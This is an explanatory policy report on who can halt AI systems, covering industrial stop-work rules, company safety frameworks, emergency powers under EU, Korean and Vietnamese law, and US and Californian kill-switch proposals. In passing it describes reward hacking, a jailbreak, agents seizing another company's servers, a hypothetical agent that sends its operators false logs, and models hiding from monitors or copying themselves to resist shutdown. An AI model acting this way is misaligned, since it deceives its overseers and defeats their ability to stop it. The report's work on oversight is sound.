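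The federal safety statute doesn't mention a right to refuse work. The Supreme Court unanimously found that the Secretary of Labor could infer one, because Congress had wanted to prevent injuries. But as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) points out, employers don't have to pay workers for the time they spend refusing, so an employee who is right about the danger can still lose a day's wages.

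This right would rarely help someone worried about an AI system. It covers danger to the worker, whereas an agent that leaks medical records harms other people. Refusal also works by withholding labour the job needs. Nobody could clear the Whirlpool screen without climbing onto it. But an AI agent keeps running after an engineer refuses to supervise it, and is then more dangerous because nobody is watching it.

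California's refinery rule lets workers refuse dangerous work and gives them a route to someone who can shut the plant down. The rule followed the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Investigators found that Chevron's safety experts had recommended action against pipe corrosion in five reports, and that managers hadn't acted on them. According to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, the pipe failed exactly where the experts had predicted. Regulations at the time didn't require the company to follow their advice.

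The rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, took effect in October 2017. It divides the powers as follows.

| Who | What they may do | On what grounds | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee, including contractors' staff | Refuse a task | It could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm | Objection that halts only their own work |
| Any employee, including contractors' staff | Recommend a full or partial shutdown to the unit's operator | A process safety hazard | Escalation |
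| The qualified operator in charge of the unit | Order a full or partial shutdown | A process safety hazard | Stop |
| Any employee, including contractors' staff | Report a hazard, anonymously if they wish | A hazard | Objection; a written report must get a written reply within 30 days |

The employee and the operator need the same kind of evidence, but the employee can only recommend a shutdown, and the operator decides whether to carry it out. This keeps an untrained person from shutting a unit down in a dangerous way. It also leaves the employee dependent on one colleague, and the rule sets no deadline for the operator's answer. The employer must at least document each recommendation and each shutdown, so investigators can later tell whether anyone ignored a warning.

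The rule is stricter about recommendations from formal safety reviews, such as hazard analyses and accident investigations. An employer may reject one only by showing in writing that it rests on material factual errors, has nothing to do with process safety, or is infeasible. Cost alone doesn't make a recommendation infeasible. Under this rule, Chevron could not have set aside five reports without justifying it in writing on one of these grounds.

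An AI company could copy most of this. Any employee could recommend halting a model, a named engineer on each shift could order the halt, and the company would log both recommendations and orders. Managers who overruled a safety team would have to give a reason from a short list, which would exclude launch deadlines.

Legal protections like these can also weaken. After the oil industry sued over the refinery rule, the state proposed changes as part of a settlement. The proposed text, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), keeps the stop-work powers but narrows who may represent employees in safety planning. A union-backed bill would write the existing protections into statute. Nick Plurkowski, a local leader of the United Steelworkers, told LAist that in this industry the rules have to spell out that "it's okay to refuse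 work that could lead to your death".

### What AI companies' policies provide

Perez claims that none of the frontier safety frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model that is already running. Perez also examines Microsoft's more general standard for AI products.

| Policy | Delaying or withholding a model | Halting one already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Will delay development and deployment as needed in two defined situations | No procedure |
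| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Will withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No procedure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Will halt development of a model with "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | No procedure; relies on containing a misaligned model |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard (2022) | Requires teams to fix or discontinue a system that proves unfit for its purpose | Teams must describe how to interrupt it and turn features off |

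Anthropic's policy mostly supports Perez's view. Its two firm promises to delay both concern models that could automate AI research. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has one. The other applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic explains that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

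Outside those situations, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". In an April 2026 update, Anthropic stresses that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer review Risk Reports that cover all the company's publicly deployed models. These reviews give them an occasion to withdraw a running model, but only every few months. The policy doesn't specify who can order an urgent halt, what evidence would justify one, or what conditions must be met before a restart.

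An earlier version of the policy, from May 2025, went further. In it, Anthropic promised to act promptly if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could put in place at once. The same two executives could approve interim measures, such as blocking the model's responses or switching to a less capable model for some subjects. Anthropic tested existing models as well as new ones under that policy, so the measures could have applied to a model in use. Perez's claim is right about the current text but would have been harder to defend a year earlier.

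Microsoft's standard comes closest to treating a halt as something engineers must plan. It requires developers to describe a rollback plan and how long a switched-off feature takes to disappear everywhere. However, it assumes that the means of stopping already exist and doesn't require anyone to build them.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further in October 2026. He argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). Under this proposal, someone would always have the authority to stop a model mid-task, but each company would still have to choose that person and decide how much evidence they need.

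Companies also have rules outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI's one-hour pause rule for its most severe alerts is more concrete than anything in the four policies, though the company wrote it for its own training and tests. A customer couldn't learn from the Preparedness Framework who can halt ChatGPT outside working hours.

### Internal stops at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have halted their own work without such procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers measure success. In April it froze its production reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither step until August 31.

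OpenAI announced a narrower pause on August 7. It was developing a model called Astra and could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It continued development but paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had not ruled out that the model was at that level, but it had not confirmed it either, so it could keep developing the model without clearly breaking the promise. A rule that applied whenever OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability would have required a full halt.

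These three stops are good evidence that both companies will interrupt valuable work over a safety concern. They are weaker evidence that either would withdraw a product people pay for, because none of the stops took a model away from customers. In each case the company itself judged the evidence and decided the extent of the stop. Outsiders could not have questioned Anthropic's decision to resume training, because for months they didn't know training had stopped.

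### Why people leave a stop unused

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, on Boston's transit network. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but none of the riders pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

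Indifference is only part of the explanation. At least two riders tried to help, and Perez cites a study in which a bystander intervened in nine out of ten street conflicts. The riders who pulled at McCluskey may not have noticed the button or thought of using it.

After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the campaign worked, because news coverage of the death had also taught people about the button, and the second group of riders may have included someone quicker to act.

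Pilots have the training, full authority and a clear rule for abandoning an unstable approach, but they seldom do it. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high as it nears the runway. Pilots are then supposed to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in one, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites.

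The figure doesn't show why, but one likely reason is that most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so crews learn that carrying on works. Staff who supervise AI agents could easily learn the same lesson. An engineer who has let 50 odd-looking test runs continue without harm has some reason to let the next one continue, even though that run may be the one that causes harm.

Attention also fades when people watch a process that rarely needs them, as supervisors of a reliable agent normally do, and automation bias makes this worse. Perez points out that overseers can make the opposite mistake and, out of distrust, override a machine that is right. Training them to be more suspicious would therefore not necessarily improve their decisions.

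Fear of blame is harder to measure. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for an overseer who absorbs the blame for a system that somebody else controls. That may give the overseer a reason to stop the system early, but a mistaken stop also brings blame. Its harm is obvious and easy to trace to one person, whereas the harm from carrying on may appear weeks later and have many causes. An employee who expects managers to notice only mistaken stops will tend to wait.

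Little direct evidence shows how often this happens at AI companies. OpenAI's unexplained decision on June 27 to let its test continue may have been a simple misjudgment. California requires refinery employers to assess, at least every five years, whether they have kept bonus schemes from discouraging hazard reports.

### Getting people to stop sooner

People who wait until they are sure will usually stop too late. As with escalation, the expected loss has to exceed the cost. If a stop costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth ordering when the chance *p* that the alarm is real satisfies

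*p* > *C* / *L*

If pausing an expense agent costs $500 in delayed work and would prevent a $20,000 loss, staff should pause it whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2.5%. At that threshold, 39 of every 40 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who treats each of them as a mistake will teach staff to wait until they are far more certain than is best for the company.

A no-blame rule protects anyone who stops a system in good faith, even if they were wrong. London's railway byelaws similarly penalise people for using an emergency system "without reasonable cause", but not for honest mistakes. A company should also ask for reasons when staff decide *not* to stop a system after a serious alarm. Otherwise only the person who stops it has to explain themselves. Sato's requirement has the same bias, since it calls for a justification to end a session but usually not to approve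 an action.

Authorising more people raises the chance that someone will act. Suppose a single on-call engineer would notice and stop 60% of faults. If 20 employees could each stop the agent, and each had a 10% chance of noticing a fault and acting on it, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

With five $20,000 faults a year, the improvement would save about $28,000. If each employee also stopped the agent wrongly once every two years, the ten false stops would cost $5,000.

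That calculation assumes that the employees decide independently, which people often don't. Each rider who walked past McCluskey may have made it easier for the next to assume that nothing was wrong or that help was coming. The benefit of 20 buttons could then be much smaller, while the false stops would remain. A partial solution is to let anyone press the button but make one named person responsible for watching.

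False stops can also do much more harm than delaying paperwork. The 219 malicious alarms that one British train operator recorded in 2018 caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Its policy had reduced the risk of prank stops but increased the worse risk that riders wouldn't know how to stop an escalator in an emergency. The authority could instead have made the stop gentler or punished misuse.

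A stop can also go unused because staff have never found the control, and drills can help with that. CoSAI's quarterly discussion exercise would test whether staff know the plan, but not whether the engineer on call at night has the right password. A better drill would set off a realistic alarm on a test agent without warning, then measure how long the engineer takes to stop the agent. Some of the alarms should be false, so that staff practise stopping a system without certainty and see that nobody minds an unnecessary stop.

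People also need to know that their stop has worked. In August 2013, smoke filled a carriage on a London Underground train at Holland Park. Passengers pulled the alarm, which reached the driver as designed, but they saw little or no response, and about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A stop control for an AI agent should therefore confirm at once that it has received the command, then show which activity has ended and which is still running, because a worried employee who can't tell whether the stop has worked may start pulling cables.

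An automatic stop avoids human hesitation. Some aircraft have systems that can take control from the crew when a pilot approaches the limits of safe flight. For unstable approaches, the industry has so far preferred automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A warning lets the pilot continue the landing if they judge that a go-around would be more dangerous, but they may also continue when they should go around, which is the failure behind the 3% figure.

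Whether an AI agent should be paused automatically or by a person who receives an alarm depends on how much harm a false stop would do and how quickly the agent could cause harm. An automatic pause suits a test of an unreleased model, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and nobody outside depends on the result. It would have suited OpenAI's cybersecurity tests very well. If an agent manages a hospital's blood supplies, an automatic pause could endanger patients. A loud alarm to a named pharmacist with the authority to stop the agent is probably safer, provided that somebody else takes over if the pharmacist doesn't respond.

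## What the law requires and when officials can order a stop

A government can order a company to stop an AI system regardless of the company's own rules on who may halt it, though few governments have a law written for this purpose. When the United States acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

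Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to Perez, Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave that version only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, in a programme it ran with the government.

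At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

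The order therefore affected far more people than it named. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and the many Americans among them also lost access. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that AI companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality. A company that could do so could carry out such an order more narrowly.

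Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that every safeguard in the industry has similar narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

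The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic regained permission to offer Fable 5 on June 30 and made it available worldwide again on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the jailbreak.

As of October, the government had not published the order, its legal basis, the evidence for it or any specific national-security finding. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. Public accounts also differ on who sent the order. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* attributes it to the White House, while Perez attributes it to the Commerce Department.

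Almost everything known about the jailbreak therefore comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order. Access returned once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, which suggests that the government cared about this particular one, but doesn't show that the danger justified withdrawing the models. Anthropic's best argument is that other models could do the same thing, which would be easy to test if someone published the demonstration.

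In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request. The government's only leverage was a set of voluntary agreements. No law about stopping AI applied to either OpenAI or Anthropic. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had issued shortly before, recognises the risks of advanced models and agents but doesn't specify who may halt one. It also states that its section on advanced models doesn't authorise any compulsory licensing or approval before release. The order divides AI security tasks among five officials without naming a lead, and Perez finds that none of them was involved in stopping Anthropic's models.

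### Who may stop a system under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the task of stopping an AI system among several parties. It defines a "provider" as the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The provider builds the control and a human overseer uses it | Interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
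| 26(5) | The deployer | Suspend its own use if it has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| 20 | The provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and inform those who distribute and use it | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| 79 | The national market surveillance authority | Require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and step in if it doesn't | August 2, 2026 |
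| 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | August 2, 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the act that contains Articles 14, 20 and 26 to 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 79 and 93 are outside that part, so they follow the act's general starting date of August 2, 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which keeps that date.

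As of December 2026, the act does not require any company in the EU to build a stop button. Many existing systems may never need one, because the act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The authorities' powers already apply, including Article 79, which lets an authority act against a system that breaks the act's rules. But most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until the end of 2027. Until then, an authority will probably use Article 79 mainly to enforce the act's transparency rules and its bans, such as the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on December 2.

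Once all of these articles apply, if a hospital discovers that its scan-reading tool is missing tumours, the radiologist can halt the tool with the control that the provider built. The hospital must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authority. Other hospitals can keep using the tool until they notice the fault themselves or the provider acts. If the provider does nothing, the authority can order it to correct or recall the tool, and the provider may have up to 15 working days before the authority has to step in.

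Perez describes this arrangement as a chain of notifications. The act sets the order in which the parties inform each other but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the tool has stopped running. Authorities are also not allowed to use the Article 14 stop button. They can stop a running system only by ordering a recall, which the act defines broadly enough to include disabling the system's use.

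The duty to act can also fall on a company badly placed to carry it out. If a software firm puts its own name on the scan-reading tool or modifies it substantially, the firm becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but its only remaining duty is to give the new provider information, technical access and other help. The act ties that duty mainly to the checks a system must pass before it goes on sale.

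Article 93 is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to a general-purpose model itself. A company that ignores the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a European official had wanted Fable 5 withdrawn after August 2, this article would have provided a published legal basis, which the American order lacked.

The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, now has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems that the 2026 reform placed under it. It can order companies to give it access to their systems and preserve data, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. But if a national authority asks the office to intervene, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. It can act sooner on its own initiative, and a quick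 response to an emergency would depend on it doing so.

### Emergency powers in Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient of the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

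Companies don't have to build the shutdown, which weakens the power to order one. The science minister may only recommend that they include it, so an agency could order a company to use a control the company never installed. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no institution coordinates them. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fix this. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation, and it funds research into how the emergency shutdown might work.

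Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns the task more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined.

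Officials in Vietnam can usually intervene only after a serious incident, which is later than in Korea. The exception is for systems that were in use before the law took effect. These have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time officials may request a suspension without waiting for an incident if they decide that a system risks causing serious harm.

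Suppose an AI agent in a hospital begins ordering the wrong doses of a drug and a nurse catches the first few. A Korean agency could demand an immediate shutdown because patients are in imminent danger. A Vietnamese agency might first have to show that the near misses already counted as a serious incident. In the EU, once the postponed rules apply, the hospital would have to suspend its use of the system. Before ordering a stop, the EU authority would have to find that the system broke the rules or that it presented a risk despite complying with them.

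### What forty instruments contain

Perez compared forty laws, standards and policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the requirements in the EU act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law apply to a system in operation.

The other four stop a service or a customer's use of it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, let regulators order a company to suspend a service, but only if the company refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Under California's law on labelling AI-generated content, a provider must revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer modifies the system so that it can no longer add the label, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

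The figure of seven in forty makes stopping rules look rarer than they are, because 12 of the forty are international principles or agreements, technical standards and company policies, most of which were never meant to be binding. Of the 28 national and regional instruments, 13 are similar US state laws on companion chatbots. If those count as one, seven of 16 instruments contain a binding stop. However the others are counted, only three apply to a running system. Perez's three include EU rules that have passed but don't yet apply. The EU's stop button and its deployers' duty to suspend have both been postponed, so only the Korean and Vietnamese provisions are in force.

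All seven leave large gaps. Someone can stop an agent at several sites where none of the seven requires a halt, and none covers the servers, chips or electricity behind the agent. None defines a safe state for an AI system or sets out what a company must show before restarting it. One of the Chinese measures, on chatbots that imitate people, at least requires a provider that stops its service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records.

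The survey isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out laws for particular sectors, such as the Texas law that requires the state to suspend or restrict a self-driving vehicle that isn't in a safe condition. Perez lists the United Kingdom among eight countries with no binding AI statute in July 2026, so a British minister who wanted to halt an AI system would have to rely on more general laws.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

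On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a federal power to stop AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would cover a system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

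These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
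- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance itself, which no law in Perez's survey requires.

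A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, following the principle that an objection to a stop shouldn't suspend it. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal, so a mistaken order could last a week before the company got an answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting, so a company that had fixed the problem would have no defined way to get the order lifted.

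A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company near the bill's revenue threshold, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would take in more each day than the maximum fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and such a company would probably worry more about a court order.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never released. The government could argue that the testing exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill describes "red-teaming",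 its main example of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill would be clearer if it covered any test that affects outsiders' systems.

The Secretary probably couldn't have used this power against Fable 5, because a jailbreak that uncovers a few known flaws isn't on the list of incidents. But the bill wouldn't have prevented an order under export controls.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In September, the Senate had blocked a simpler Republican bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have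 required developers to build in a way to shut their systems down.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, the president and executives from six technology companies signed an accord that recommends four layers of internal and external checks on advanced AI. According to Perez, the accord contains nothing about halting a system.

### California's proposals

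In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the model, its training and every modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use this capability, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

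In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to Kuang (2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff, along with independent audits, but did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). It gave state agencies until November 16 to make recommendations (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*).

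The recommendations Newsom released on November 18 would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). As summarised there, the trigger is much looser than the federal bill's list of incidents, though a future law could define it more tightly. California officials don't have this power yet. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to create it.

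The PAUSE Act, another Californian bill that failed, covered companion chatbots. If a user gave two credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying to that user until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. A rule this precise is easier to write for a single product with a known danger than for a general-purpose model.

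### Why officials may be unable to cut the power

An order to a developer works only if the developer can stop the system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined what US officials could do if the developer couldn't. They concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity fast enough.

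The study arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs, from the most precise to the bluntest:

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials force network companies to disconnect it.
6. Officials have the electricity grid cut it off.

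Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a mid-sized firm that licenses an advanced model, modifies it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented servers. The firm's agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, and creates new credentials that nobody has a full list of. It also sends the firm false logs. The model's developer can't intervene, because the licence gives it no control over the modified agent or the servers.

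Even then, cutting the grid connection might not help. Officials would have to find the right building, and data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent cases when they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues think that unless the companies involved cooperate, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time.

The study's conclusion covers only what officials could legally compel, and a data centre's operator can still switch off its own equipment. The study also sets aside two extreme cases. In a national catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles, and an agent that could copy itself elsewhere faster than anyone could issue an order would survive the loss of power.

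Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates the problem. The mid-sized firm in their scenario would probably earn less than $500 million a year from its agent, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The developer might well be covered, but it would have no way to stop the agent if ordered to. The bill lets the Secretary revise the definition of a covered company, but only through a new rule, which nobody could write in the middle of an emergency.

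### Should officials have this power?

The main argument for letting officials order a stop is that companies otherwise decide for themselves whether to stop their own systems. Under Article 26 of the EU act, a deployer suspends a system only if it thinks it has reason to. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, developers promise to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each developer decides what is acceptable. Perez calls these self-judging triggers. A company that withdraws a popular model loses revenue immediately and may permanently lose customers to a competitor, so it has a reason to interpret unclear evidence optimistically.

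Even while objecting to the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The disagreement is therefore largely about the conditions for using that power.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that lawmakers' plans leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act covers who and what fairly well. It is weaker on when a shutdown is justified, because it counts a system as out of control if it pursues any unintended goal. Read literally, that might include GPT-4o when it flattered its users. An order would have to be proportionate, but the official who issues it would also be the first to judge whether it was.

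Loose conditions for ordering a stop make the power easier to abuse. An official could threaten a shutdown to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help a competitor. The bill offers some protection, since the Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress and a court could review it. But it exempts the non-public information that companies submit from public-records laws, so outsiders might again be unable to judge the evidence.

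Companies usually know their models better than officials do, and in June Anthropic could quickly compare the jailbreak with what other models could do. But that knowledge only helps if companies use it, and OpenAI let its tests continue after its own staff had investigated an alert. Giella quotes Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates making a different objection, that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The July incident only partly supports him. OpenAI's agents took control of another company's servers, but OpenAI was able to halt them once it knew what they were doing. The larger failure was in detection, which is a good reason to require monitoring, but someone still has to act on what the monitoring finds.

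The best reason for caution in ordering a shutdown is the harm it does to users. Suppose losing a model costs each of 200 million users $1 a day. A 19-day withdrawal, about as long as Fable 5's, would cost $3.8 billion. If there were a 10% chance that the danger was real, the threatened loss would have to be at least $38 billion to justify the withdrawal. Blocking only the dangerous type of request, if it made up 1% of use, would cost $38 million and be justified by a threatened loss of $380 million. The federal bill would require the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but would not explicitly require this when the Secretary orders a particular shutdown.

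A law could reduce most of these risks by making emergency orders short and narrow. For example, an official could suspend one capability of a model for 72 hours after giving the company the evidence in writing, in confidence if necessary. A longer or broader stop would need approval from a judge advised by independent technical experts, and the order would have to state what the company must show to restart. Under such a law, the government could still have acted against Fable 5 on June 12, but it would have had to show its evidence to a judge to extend the stop past June 15.

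## Which instrument applies at each stage of deployment

Emergency orders from officials would affect only a few systems, and only briefly. Developers and deployers decide far more often whether to release a system, pause it or bring it back. The best instrument for each decision depends largely on how many people rely on the system by then. The allocation below is based on the harm a mistaken stop would do at each stage and who has the information to act.

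| Stage | Leading instrument | Supporting instruments | Who holds the leading instrument | What passes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Stop | Escalation from monitors; objections from staff | The developer's on-call team | A record of alarms and stops, and a stop control that someone has tested |
| Release decision | Objection | Escalation to senior managers | Staff and outside evaluators, with a named executive who must answer | Unresolved doubts, each with a measurement that would confirm it |
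| Limited rollout | Escalation | Partial stop; objections from early users | The deployer's reviewers | Measured error rates, false-alarm rates and response times |
| Full operation | Escalation | Stop, for harm that grows quickly; objections from affected people | Operators and on-call staff | Logs, a working stop and a fallback service |
| Active incident | Incident response | Stop, usually as the first step | An incident commander | Saved evidence, the cause, and a list of affected people and unfinished work |
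| Restart | Escalation, as a request for approval | Objection; a stop that is ready to use | A manager who doesn't run the system | New limits and a period of closer watching |
| Retirement | Stop, made permanent | Objections from people who still depend on the system | The deployer, with the developer's help | Records for later disputes |

Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation has to assign each oversight role to someone, train them and give them time for it.

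### Before release

During internal deployment, stopping the system can be the first response because no customer loses a service. Stopping and other safeguards still burden the company, but that company is also creating the risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research from the security work that followed the Hugging Face incident. Monitoring OpenAI's models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

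Objection should be the main instrument at the release decision, because a delay does the least harm then. Suppose a retailer plans to let an agent issue 20 refunds a minute. If a clerk needs three minutes per refund, the agent will do the work of 60 clerks. In the week before launch, those clerks are still issuing refunds, so an objection that delays the launch by a week costs the retailer a week's savings. A year later, the clerks have other jobs, and a week without the agent would leave most customers without their refunds.

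An objector also needs less evidence before launch. A clerk who suspects the agent misreads receipts can ask for a test. After launch, the clerk has to argue against months of apparently good results, and the retailer may already have paid out money it can't recover.

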